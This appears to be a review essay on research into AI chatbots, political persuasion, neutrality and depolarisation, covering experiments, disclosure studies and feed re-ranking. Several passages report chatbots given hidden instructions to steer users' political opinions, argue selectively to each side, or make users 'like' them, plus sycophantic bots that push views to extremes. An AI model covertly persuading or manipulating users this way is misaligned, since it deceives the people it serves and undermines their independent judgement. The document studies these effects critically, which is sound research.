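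In an earlier version of the paper, Walter called this a "debatable design choice" and gave two reasons for it. People tend to favour the status quo, and the middle option would have been the most common answer if Walter hadn't excluded the people who chose it. Using the most popular answer gives some protection against a researcher imposing a personal view. But that doesn't make the answer neutral, because on other issues the most popular answer may be at one end of the scale. The preference for the status quo helps explain why the answer was popular, but it isn't a reason to think the policy is right.

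The later version of the paper defends the middle of the scale as a natural reference point when people can't agree on a target. But whoever writes the options decides where the middle falls. If the scale had run from the current level of support to sending American troops, a large increase in aid might have counted as moderate.

In the immigration experiment, the middle had a different meaning. Participants rated how much they agreed that the United States should admit fewer immigrants, and 4 meant "In between". That answer doesn't name a policy, and people might choose it because they want a very small cut, because they would admit more of some immigrants and fewer of others, or because they can't decide. Someone who moves from 6 to 4 may have found a compromise or become less sure.

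### Paid persuaders and a page of text

The second experiment tested whether a bot was better at this than older methods. Walter paired some participants with a person from the other side in a live chat. One, the persuader, could earn a $1 bonus by moving the other towards the middle. Other participants talked to the depolarising bot or read a text. The persuaders, the bot and the text all had the same ten arguments, five for each side.

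The paper gives two sample sizes, 838 and 1,122, which cover different sets of people. Of the 1,122 people who finished the experiment, 287 talked to the bot, 277 read the text and 558 chatted with another person. Of the people who chatted with each other, 275 were persuaders, which leaves 847 people whose opinions the bot, the text or a partner was meant to change. The 838 are probably those among the 847 who also completed a money-sharing game at the end, since the game's three groups (284, 283 and 271) add up to 838.

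| What participants did | Change in distance from the middle | Change in warmth towards opponents (0–100) | Change in belief that opponents share their moral values (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the bot | −0.14 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
| Talked to a paid persuader | −0.10 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Read the text | −0.24 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Walter loosely sums up the result as a fall of roughly 10 percentage points for each method. The persuaders started an average of 1.87 points from the middle. If the other groups started at about the same distance, the falls were 8% of that distance for the bot, 5% for the human persuaders and 13% for the text. The change in the human group could be due to chance.

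This experiment also had no group that just answered the question twice. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and because Walter had excluded everyone at the exact middle, some people would have moved there by chance. The persuaders' own opinions moved 0.12 points towards the middle, almost as far as those of people who talked to the bot. They may have been swayed by their own arguments, or part of the change in every group may be random.

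The text did at least as well as the conversations. No method clearly beat another in a simple comparison, but when Walter adjusted for starting opinions and other characteristics, readers of the text ended up about 0.13 points closer to the middle than either chat group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Other research also gives little reason to expect the bot to do better. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive clearly improved on a generic one. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders.

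The text may be the most interesting part of the trial for a developer choosing between the two aims, because it gave every reader the arguments for both sides, much as a neutral model would. If its effect holds up in a comparison with an untreated group, a two-sided account may bring people at least as close to the middle as a bot that argues for the middle. The developer could then moderate users' views somewhat by giving neutral answers, without having to decide that the middle is right.

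The bot did have a small advantage in how people felt about their opponents. Its users became slightly more likely to believe that opponents shared their moral values, though their rise in warmth could be due to chance. People who chatted with an opponent became colder, if anything. But they had started out 9 points warmer than the other groups, apparently because they knew they were about to meet a real person, so some of the decline may be a return to normal rather than evidence that the bot works better. In the money-sharing game, where participants could give part of a dollar to someone with an opposing opinion, all three groups gave between 20 and 25 cents on average, with no significant differences.

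### True arguments, chosen to fit the listener

The ethical objection to the depolarising bot is that it had a purpose participants couldn't see. They knew they would discuss politics with an AI, and the bot said openly that it thought the moderate position was best. But the system prompt was hidden from them, so they didn't know that Walter had chosen this position in advance for everyone, or that people on the other side would hear opposite arguments for it.

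The chatbot could tell people who wanted less support for Ukraine that the United States doesn't pay all that much, with aid at about 0.35% of a year's national income, and tell people who wanted more support that it pays a lot, around $175 billion. The first figure counts direct aid up to June 2024, and the second counts total support up to November. One of the two lists appealed to a moral duty to help Ukrainians, and the other to a moral duty to end the dying through negotiations.

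An important part of the defence is that Walter had fact-checked all of these arguments, so participants got real reasons that they could weigh and look up. A friend who argues against your opinion also leaves out the points you would make, and few people would call that manipulation. Walter adds that participation was voluntary, that the risk was no higher than in an ordinary political conversation, and that the experiments couldn't affect the 2024 election because they took place after it. Nearly two-thirds of the people who talked to the depolarising bot kept their opinion, so they could clearly resist its arguments.

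Some evidence also suggests that people moved because they had learned something. In the immigration experiment, participants who reported learning more moved slightly further towards the middle, by about 0.024 points for every 10 points on a 100-point learning scale. Trusting the source and seeing facts they already knew in a new light also predicted movement, but enjoyment didn't. Each extra argument in a conversation with the bot was associated with less movement, which is evidence against the idea that the bot wore people down.

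These are only correlations, and another table in the paper links learning to opinions further from the middle. The most likely explanation is that one analysis reversed the learning scale and the other didn't, which would give the results opposite signs. In the first experiment, at least, Walter asked participants how much of the information they already knew, so a high score meant that they had learned little. Until someone checks this, the evidence on learning only weakly supports the approach.

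A reasonable way to test whether persuasion respects someone's judgement is to ask if the persuader could explain the method without ruining the effect. A friend's arguments usually pass this test, but the depolarising bot's might not, because a participant who saw both lists would realise that the bot could make aid to Ukraine sound cheap or expensive as needed. Its system prompt also included the instruction that participants "must like you" afterwards, which has nothing to do with the quality of the reasons.

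### What disclosure changes

Walter didn't test a version that disclosed its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test in Britain, in which 1,500 adults talked to a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label saying the bot was an AI, and a third saw the label along with the bot's aim and instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with full disclosure.

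The label made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people this, which is different from telling them what a bot is for. People who learned the bot's aim argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also learned from the notice that the bot had instructions to hide its aim, which probably made them more suspicious. A bot without such instructions might lose less of its effect when people learn its aim.

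A shorter warning can work as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in beliefs by 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally.

Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased has a different effect from telling them its aim. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. A GPT-4.1 chatbot tried to talk each of them out of such a belief in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand,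 some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of these participants also read facts tying the head of OpenAI to that party and saw a photograph of him beside one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version, 28% less than with no warning. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that a general notice that AI systems can be biased and are not the final word on contested issues made almost no difference.

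The experiment shows that a drop in persuasion after a warning doesn't prove that the original persuasion was manipulative. The chatbot had instructions to stay truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus, yet the warning made it less persuasive. Some people who resisted were probably rejecting good arguments because of who seemed to be making them.

It also points to a practical problem for depolarisation. Walter's bot had roughly even effects because liberals and conservatives both moved. If one party's supporters believed the bot was biased against them, they would probably move less than the other side, and the bot would shift the average opinion towards the party that distrusted it. A developer can't fully control this, since politicians can also warn people that the bot is biased.

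Keeping the aim secret may gain a developer little in ordinary use, even though disclosure can halve the effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 Americans received a general-purpose assistant. For one group, it had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation devoted to the subject, in which they could easily tell that the bot was trying to persuade them, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

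The assistant never mentioned a basic income to four in ten people in the first group, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage economic questions. Walter's participants, by contrast, had agreed to spend six minutes on one political issue. Users of a popular assistant with a hidden depolarising instruction would rarely have such a conversation. The instruction could also drive users away. Compared with people who used an unmodified version, those in the hidden-persuasion group rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

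## Reducing hostility without moving opinions

Walter's depolarising bot moved many people's opinions but hardly changed how they felt about opponents. Some developers would prefer the opposite result, where users dislike the other side less, or see it more accurately, but still want the same policies. Researchers have looked for this effect in chatbots that play a political opponent, AI that rewords messages between people, and AI that reorders social media feeds. Only some of these researchers checked whether opinions stayed the same.

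### Talking to a bot from the other party

Contact with political opponents can reduce hostility, but many people avoid it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans to test whether a chatbot could stand in for the opponent. They told the bot to answer as a typical member of the other party, but didn't script its positions.

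One study measured how much 608 people dreaded such a conversation. Participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death. The program adjusted the time spent thinking about death until they found both options equally bad. On average, talking to a human opponent was as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for talking to a bot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so most of the gap comes from a minority who strongly dreaded talking to a human opponent.

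The other four studies measured what the conversation changed:

| Participants and conversation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people from both parties, ten minutes on environmental policy | The same people before the chat | Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points |
| 679 Democrats, ten minutes on environmental policy | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, against 17.0 and 17.1 |
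| 1,069 people from both parties, five minutes on immigration | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to talk to a real opponent, against 61% |
| 1,104 Democrats, five minutes on environmental policy | A chat about cats and dogs | Warmth 9.8 points higher at once, 1.0 point higher a week later |

The 4.3-point rise comes from a study without a control group, so some of it may reflect people answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison with cats and dogs is stronger evidence because it shows that a friendly chat with an AI isn't enough to make people warmer towards opponents. But people could still have guessed the study's aim, since someone who has just spent ten minutes asking a bot what Republicans think can probably tell why the next question is about Republicans.

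The choice to meet a real opponent is better evidence on this point because participants had to follow through on it. They could spend three minutes either talking to a member of the other party or thinking about their own death. The bot raised the share who chose the conversation by about six percentage points. The increase was clear among Republicans. Among Democrats it was smaller and could be due to chance, as could the difference between the parties.

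None of these comparisons shows that a conversation is necessary to reduce hostility. People who discussed cats and dogs learned nothing about the other party, so a page of survey results might have worked as well as the bot. In Walter's second experiment, a page of text moved opinions at least as much as a bot did.

The researchers also didn't ask participants again after the chat for their own views on the environment or immigration. The bot's task was to describe its party's views, not to win people over, but some participants may have found those views convincing. The studies therefore show that feelings changed, but not whether opinions did too.

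### Learning from an inaccurate bot

Before the chats, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. On the 1-to-5 scale used by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16, which would make the typical Republican an opponent of such products instead of a moderate supporter. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, close to the true average of 4.15.

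The bots were wrong too. When the researchers gave them the same questions, the Republican bot scored 3.08 and the Democratic bot 4.58, so both were more extreme than the people they were supposed to represent. Democrats could still learn something from the Republican bot, because its score was much closer to the truth than their own estimate of 2.16.

Republicans' slight gain in accuracy is harder to explain, since their average guess was only 0.19 points from the truth and the Democratic bot was 0.43 points away. The reason is probably that guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out in the average. Individual Republicans missed by about 0.70 points on average, so many could still learn from the bot. But a Republican who had guessed 4.1 and then adopted the bot's position would have ended up further from the truth. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the bot real survey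 figures.

The bots seem to have worked mainly by telling people things they didn't expect. One Republican bot, for instance, said it wanted to protect the environment and promote clean energy without excessive regulation. When another AI model scored all 4,012 conversations, the bots representing a party differed from the cats-and-dogs bot much more in how often they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly or empathetic they were. That difference is partly built into the design, since a bot that discusses pets can hardly contradict stereotypes about Republicans. There is better evidence from Democrats who talked to the Republican bot, because those whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer. The correlation was modest (0.22), and there was none among Republicans.

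Most of the gain in warmth disappeared within a week. The remaining 1.0-point difference could be due to chance, though an analysis better suited to the many ratings near zero found that about a fifth of the effect remained. The remaining effect seemed concentrated among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test for such a difference was inconclusive. Nobody in these studies talked to a bot repeatedly over weeks, so the studies can't show whether the effect would build up in a product people use every day.

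### Feeling cooler towards one's own side

The gap between someone's feelings towards the two parties can shrink without their hostility towards opponents falling. In the study of 500 people, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from people feeling warmer towards their opponents, and the rest came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. In another trial, one of the chatbots narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel cooler towards their own party.

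Kim and colleagues asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and explain their opinion to a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The bot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Two of the four combinations, an ally who disagrees and an opponent who agrees, go against what partisans usually expect. In the table, an ally who agrees is the baseline for the other three combinations.

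| Chatbot | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Other party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagrees | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the other two in the same row.)

Both unexpected combinations narrowed the gap. People who met an opponent who agreed with them mostly became warmer towards the other party, while those who met an ally who disagreed mostly became cooler towards their own, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the change. The result for an opponent who disagreed is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly understood the bot's position.

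If a developer wanted to reduce affective polarisation so that people would treat their opponents better, this result is close to a failure, because participants cooled towards their own party but liked the other hardly any better than before. It could be a success if the aim was to weaken blind loyalty, because someone who has noticed disagreement within their own party might be more willing to criticise its leaders. But the trial doesn't show that this happens, and people may have good reasons for loyalty, such as their party defending their rights. Developers should therefore report ratings of the two parties separately, and not count cooler feelings towards people's own party as a reduction in hostility.

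The effects are harder to interpret because the comparison group talked to a bot from their own party that agreed with everything. This may have widened the gap between the parties, much as Walter's validating bot could have reinforced opinions. The table therefore compares these conversations with talking to a like-minded ally, which Kim and colleagues regard as the normal form of political discussion, rather than with having no conversation.

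In the trial, participants' own opinions became neither clearly more moderate nor clearly more extreme. Their beliefs about the parties changed much more. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue, on a scale from 0 to 100.

That change isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers assigned the bot's position by experimental condition, regardless of how common it was in the party, and didn't compare participants' new beliefs with surveys. Suppose a Democrat wants to ban private gun ownership and a Republican bot agrees. The user may now think that many Republicans would support a ban, which is false. A bot designed to agree can therefore reduce perceived polarisation by misleading people, whereas one designed to play a typical opponent has to portray that opponent's views roughly accurately.

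When the researchers questioned 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, only one effect remained clear. People who had talked to a bot ally that disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue. They had also been the least satisfied with the conversation, which suggests few people would seek out such a bot.

### Arguing politely

In both of these projects, the bot described a party's view or reacted to the user's. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel instead tested bots that argued against people's most extreme opinions. Their two experiments, in January and February 2025, included 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, and then discussed the one on which their view was most extreme.

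One version of the bot argued bluntly. Another acknowledged the user's points, hedged its claims and ended each message by asking about the user's view. In the first experiment, a third version was polite but didn't ask such questions. A control group chatted about firefighters with a bot.

Compared with the firefighter control group, people moved towards the middle by about the same amount after talking to the listening bot (d = 0.27) and the blunt one (d = 0.28). The researchers had picked each person's most extreme opinion, so some answers would have been less extreme the second time anyway. The control group shows how much movement to expect without an argument.

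People's feelings towards opponents depended on the bot's style. On the thermometer, the listening bot made people warmer towards opponents than the firefighter chat did (0.23), and much warmer than the blunt bot did (0.55), so the blunt bot apparently left people colder than the firefighter chat did. On a second measure, which asked whether opponents were selfish, intelligent and so on, the blunt bot did about as well as the firefighter chat, so the evidence that it did harm is mixed. The polite bot that asked no questions was no better for feelings than the firefighter chat.

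These experiments suggest how a developer might reduce hostility without moving opinions, though they didn't achieve this themselves. The arguments seem to have changed people's opinions and the listening seems to have changed their feelings, so a bot that listened to people's political views without arguing against them might change only their feelings. Hruschka and Appel didn't test such a bot, and they measured everything immediately after the chat, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. They also limit the aim to disputes where both positions are compatible with a democratic constitution, and don't recommend bringing people closer to racist or sexist views.

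Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most argued with an AI, while 58 wrote an essay alone. This comparison tests whether the AI adds anything to writing out an argument.

Overall, it didn't clearly do so. People who defended their own view against the AI became less hostile than people who argued against their own view with it (0.21), but they also moved further towards the other side's opinion (0.20). They became less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended their view in an essay (0.35). The essay group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of the AI. But its results again show that an exercise can improve feelings while changing other attitudes a developer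 meant to leave alone.

### More partisan comments, less abuse

Outside experiments, people can use a chatbot to write political messages as well as to discuss politics. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examined 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and found that comments became more ideologically extreme but less hostile after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

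The researchers couldn't randomly decide who had access to ChatGPT, so they used the previous year as a control. The effect is

(change after 30 November 2022) − (change after 30 November 2021).

This removes seasonal patterns, such as people arguing less over the holidays, but not other differences between the two years, such as the congressional elections of November 2022. The researchers checked for these by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, and found no similar rise in polarisation.

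They scored the comments' ideology by comparing their wording with speeches in Congress, where Republicans are more likely to say "illegal immigrants", for instance, and Democrats "gun violence". On a scale from −1 to 1, liberals' and conservatives' comments each moved about 0.003 points further from the centre. Average toxicity fell by about 0.002 from 0.173, or roughly 1%. A reader would probably not notice these changes, although they look large as percentiles because most comments have very similar scores.

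The study measured what people wrote, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinions or feelings changed, as its authors acknowledge. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a comment might post a more formal version with more of the phrases politicians use, and the scoring method could count this as a more extreme position even if the person's opinion was the same.

The proposed explanation is that the model tends to agree with whatever it is replying to. A liberal who used it to answer another liberal would sound more liberal, and one who used it to answer a conservative would sound more moderate. The first effect was stronger, so polarisation rose overall.

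This is plausible, but the evidence depends on a program that estimates whether a person wrote a comment, and the program seems unreliable. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. Most of the rise in partisan wording came from people who rarely posted, while the drop in hostility was clearer among frequent posters, who showed fewer signs of using AI. Perhaps they adapted to a politer forum, but something else may also have made them more civil.

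### Rewording messages between opponents

A developer can also use AI to help opponents talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues describe trying this in October 2022, when they paired 1,574 Americans for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested ways for one person to reword messages before sending them.

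The model offered three versions. One repeated the other person's point to show understanding, one acknowledged that the other person had a legitimate view, and one was simply more polite. All were meant to keep the sender's position on guns. If someone had written "More gun laws won't stop criminals", the model might suggest "I can see that you care about safety, but I don't think more gun laws would stop criminals." Senders could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds of them.

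The people who received the reworded messages benefited most. When their partner had seen at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for people who disagreed with them about guns, and about 6 points higher in full-length chats. The people who used the assistant didn't enjoy the conversation more, but their respect increased by a similar amount.

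People in this experiment's control group also talked to a real opponent about guns, so the difference comes from the assistant rather than from meeting someone with another opinion. Opinions on gun laws moved slightly in both groups, but no more with the assistant than without it. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to reducing hostility without adding any pressure on opinions.

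Participants also said whether they respected their opponents' opinions and thought it important to understand them. These questions come closer to Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies than a feeling thermometer does. But nearly three months later, the researchers found no trace of the benefit.

### Re-ordering posts on X

An AI model can also change which messages people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, with a browser extension that re-ordered people's feeds on X. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, before the presidential election.

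Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to a language model. The model checked each political post for the eight attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues measured in their megastudy, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. If a post expressed at least four of them, the model flagged it as hostile.

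The experiment lasted ten days. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Each of these groups had its own control group, whose members used the same extension and had the same short delay but saw an unchanged feed. Comparing each group with its controls therefore separates the effect of changing the feed from the effects of the election campaign or of taking part in a study.

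People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of seeing fewer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been trying to please the researchers. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference wasn't detectable in the survey afterwards.

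The main results cover feelings rather than opinions on policy, so the experiment can't show that opinions stayed the same. Opinions seem less likely to change than in a debate with a chatbot, because nobody argued for a policy. But hostile posts can also contain information and arguments that readers would no longer see.

The researchers measured the lasting effect only one day after the experiment. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says the effect might fade or build up over time. A platform could keep re-ordering posts for as long as people use it, so it may matter less than with a single chat if the effect fades once the treatment stops, though users might get used to a calmer feed.

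### How one rule can affect two sides unequally

The extension applied the same rule to everyone, which is neutral treatment in the terms used earlier, but its effect was unequal. Before the re-ordering began, the model flagged 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54% of those in Democrats', so the rule would push down a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds.

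These figures cover the posts people see but don't show who wrote them. A hostile post in a Republican's feed could come from a Republican or from a Democrat whom the algorithm recommended, so the figures don't show which party's supporters would lose more of their audience if X adopted the rule.

Effects can be unequal simply because one group does something more often than another. *F\*\*\* You Biden* (2026) studied political replies on X during an election period. In both parties, people's replies to the other side were slightly more toxic than their replies to their own side. But 3.6 times as many Republican-leaning accounts engaged with Democratic content as Democratic-leaning accounts engaged with Republican content.

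Suppose 3,600 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats each write one reply to the other side, and one in ten replies from each group is hostile. A rule against hostile replies would hide 360 written by Republicans and 100 written by Democrats. It would hide the same share of each group's replies, yet Republicans could truthfully say that it had hidden more than three times as many of theirs. Democrats would also benefit more, because they had been receiving most of the hostile replies.

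Ordinary ranking algorithms can have unequal effects as well, so a platform doesn't avoid the problem by leaving its existing algorithm alone. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compared Twitter's recommended feed with a chronological one during the 2022 congressional elections. The recommended feed leaned slightly further right. The shift was 0.12 on the study's scale, much smaller than the 1.54 difference between accounts that followed right-leaning networks and those that followed left-leaning ones.

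Unequal reach also doesn't necessarily mean an unequal effect on feelings. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the re-ordering changed their warmth towards the other party. However, only 425 participants were Republicans, spread over four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Before accepting an unequal result, a developer should check whether the model applies the same rule to both sides. A model might recognise insults against one party more readily than insults against the other. One check is to swap the parties' names in a post and score it again. If "Democrats are traitors" gets a higher score than "Republicans are traitors", part of the unequal result comes from the model rather than from the posts.

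The same thing can happen with a chatbot. If a model refuses to write insults about political opponents, and one party's supporters ask for them more often, it will refuse those supporters more often. A count of refusals would then make the model look biased, even if it treated equivalent requests from both sides the same way.

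## Finding where the two aims conflict and deciding which gives way

A model can treat both parties alike and still drive them further apart. It can also bring them closer together by favouring a position between them, which is not neutral. Neutrality and depolarisation are therefore different aims, although the same answer often serves both.

How far the two aims overlap depends on the kind of neutrality the developer promises. A developer who promises that no user's opinion will change can't also promise to make opinions more moderate, though the model could still make people less hostile. If the developer promises only to treat both sides alike, the model can meet both aims, either one alone, or neither.

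### Four combinations

| | Division falls | Division rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | The model gives both parties' supporters accurate survey figures about each other | The model writes equally strong one-sided essays for both camps |
| **Not neutral** | The model persuades everyone to accept the middle option | The model writes attack speeches for one party and refuses to write them for the other |

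Survey figures serve both aims unless the truth about opponents is worse than people had guessed.

The essays are neutral in treatment, since each camp gets equally good help, but it is less certain whether they increase division. The closest evidence concerns chatbots that agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with agreeable bots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while bots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Yet participants considered the agreeable bots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Users on both sides might therefore consider a bot neutral even as it pushed them apart. This risk may depend on the topic or the bot's instructions, because Walter's validating bot didn't clearly make people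 more extreme.

Persuasion towards the centre can reduce division, but it favours one position over the rest. Walter concedes that people broadly agree depolarisation is worthwhile, but only until someone names the position everyone should move to.

A slanted model can fail at both aims. In Potter and colleagues' study, some Trump supporters who noticed a model's bias towards Biden moved further towards Trump.

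### The same push on a hundred people

An average can hide these conflicts. The figures below illustrate this with 100 hypothetical people on a 7-point opinion scale whose midpoint is 4.

| | 50 people at 2 and 50 at 6; a model pushes everyone one point outwards | 30 people at 2 and 70 at 6; a model pulls everyone one point inwards |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | 1 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| Average opinion | 4 before, 4 after | 4.8 before, 4.4 after |
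| Average distance from the midpoint | 2 before, 3 after | 2 before, 1 after |
| Gap between the camps | 4 before, 6 after | 4 before, 2 after |

In the first population, a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the model had no effect, although it had made everyone more extreme.

In the second, the model halved both the distance from the midpoint and the gap between the camps. But the average also moved 0.4 points towards the smaller camp, because 70 people moved down the scale and only 30 moved up. If a share p of the population starts below the midpoint and everyone moves inwards by d points, the average changes by

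d × (2p − 1),

which is zero only when the camps are the same size.

Whether the smaller side gains depends on how opinions turn into policy. Nobody crossed the midpoint, so a yes-or-no referendum would still end 70 to 30. But if politicians aim for the average opinion, or if people with milder views are less likely to vote, the smaller side benefits.

The developer could keep the average at 4.8 by moving the smaller camp 1.4 points inwards and the larger camp only 0.6, but the model would probably have to argue harder with members of the smaller camp. When the camps are unequal, a developer who wants to moderate opinions may have to choose between treating people equally and keeping the average where it was. Real people also don't all move by the same amount. In Walter's trial, those with stronger pro-Ukraine views were more likely to moderate.

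This problem comes from moving people's opinions on policy. A model that only made people less hostile to their opponents, or corrected their beliefs about them, wouldn't shift the average opinion, which is a good reason to prefer those kinds of depolarisation.

### Four ways to combine the aims

A developer who cares about both aims needs a rule for cases where they conflict. To compare the options, imagine three replies to a question about immigration, with illustrative scores where lower is better:

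| Reply | Departure from neutrality | Division left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out each side's reasons | 0 | 6 |
| Does the same, then stresses what the two sides share | 1 | 5 |
| Argues for a compromise | 4 | 1 |

A developer who puts neutrality first limits how far a reply may depart from neutrality, then picks the least divisive reply within that limit. With a limit of 1, the developer picks the second reply.

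This rule gives a bad result when every neutral option does harm. On the night of a disputed election, supporters of both parties might ask for speeches that portray the other party's voters as enemies of the country. If neutrality means helping fully with any speech, the model will write equally inflammatory speeches for both sides. The developer would need a separate safety rule, which could still be neutral if it applied to both parties.

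A developer who puts depolarisation first limits how much division a reply may leave, then picks the most neutral reply within that limit. With a limit of 2, only the compromise qualifies.

The two aims can conflict over protest. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that rewarding content that bridges divides can conflict with the dissent and disagreement that democracy needs. If people who can't legally marry ask for help with a leaflet demanding that right, a model trying to reduce polarisation might tone it down to avoid angering some readers. Even if the model tones down their opponents' leaflet just as much, this favours the opponents, because they only need the law to stay as it is.

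**A weighted sum.** The developer adds the two scores and picks the reply with the lowest total:

total = departure from neutrality + w × division left.

The weight w sets how much division matters. At w = 0.5 the totals are 3, 3.5 and 4.5, so the first reply has the lowest total and is chosen. At w = 1 they are 6, 6 and 5, so the compromise is chosen. The choice switches at w = 0.8, and the second reply is not chosen at any weight. A small change in w can therefore take the model from making no attempt at depolarisation to openly arguing for a compromise.

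A sum also lets a large enough fall in division offset any amount of bias. A model that calmed the public by quietly favouring the governing party could get the best total. The total also depends on which kind of division the developer counts. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, comments became more extreme but less hostile, so the total could go up or down.

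Tessler and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. It could choose a group statement by adding up everyone's approval or by counting only the most dissatisfied person's. Both methods assume that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and both may reward exaggeration. Adding neutrality and depolarisation together requires an even bolder assumption, that there is a correct exchange rate between bias and hostility.

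Weighted sums can still work when the people they affect help set the weights. Tessler and colleagues cite the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the public consultation behind it took 20 years.

A company could choose a different aim for each setting, keeping its general assistant neutral and using the same model for depolarisation in a mediation service. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, already allows something like this. It forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, but gives other companies that build on them broad latitude to set a point of view. For example, a company could instruct its chatbot to oppose affirmative action.

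Users may not know which setting they are in, a risk OpenAI acknowledges about that example. A newspaper might add a chatbot to its website with a hidden instruction to bring readers together. A reader who asked whether a minister lied could then mistake a softened answer for a neutral one.

For a general assistant, the strongest case is for putting neutrality first. Its users haven't asked anyone to change how they feel about their opponents, and a developer can check for equal treatment before release far more easily than for effects on division. This still allows depolarisation when a user asks for it. Under OpenAI's rules, for instance, the model should argue back when a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." Depolarisation makes more sense as a separate aim for a service that people choose because they want to settle a dispute, provided that the service states the aim openly.

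### Six requests compared

The right answer also depends on what the user wants. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed senior experts about how to judge the neutrality of AI answers on news and politics. The experts settled on a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type, because a neutral answer to a factual question differs from a neutral answer to a "should" question. Two other experts then independently judged about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

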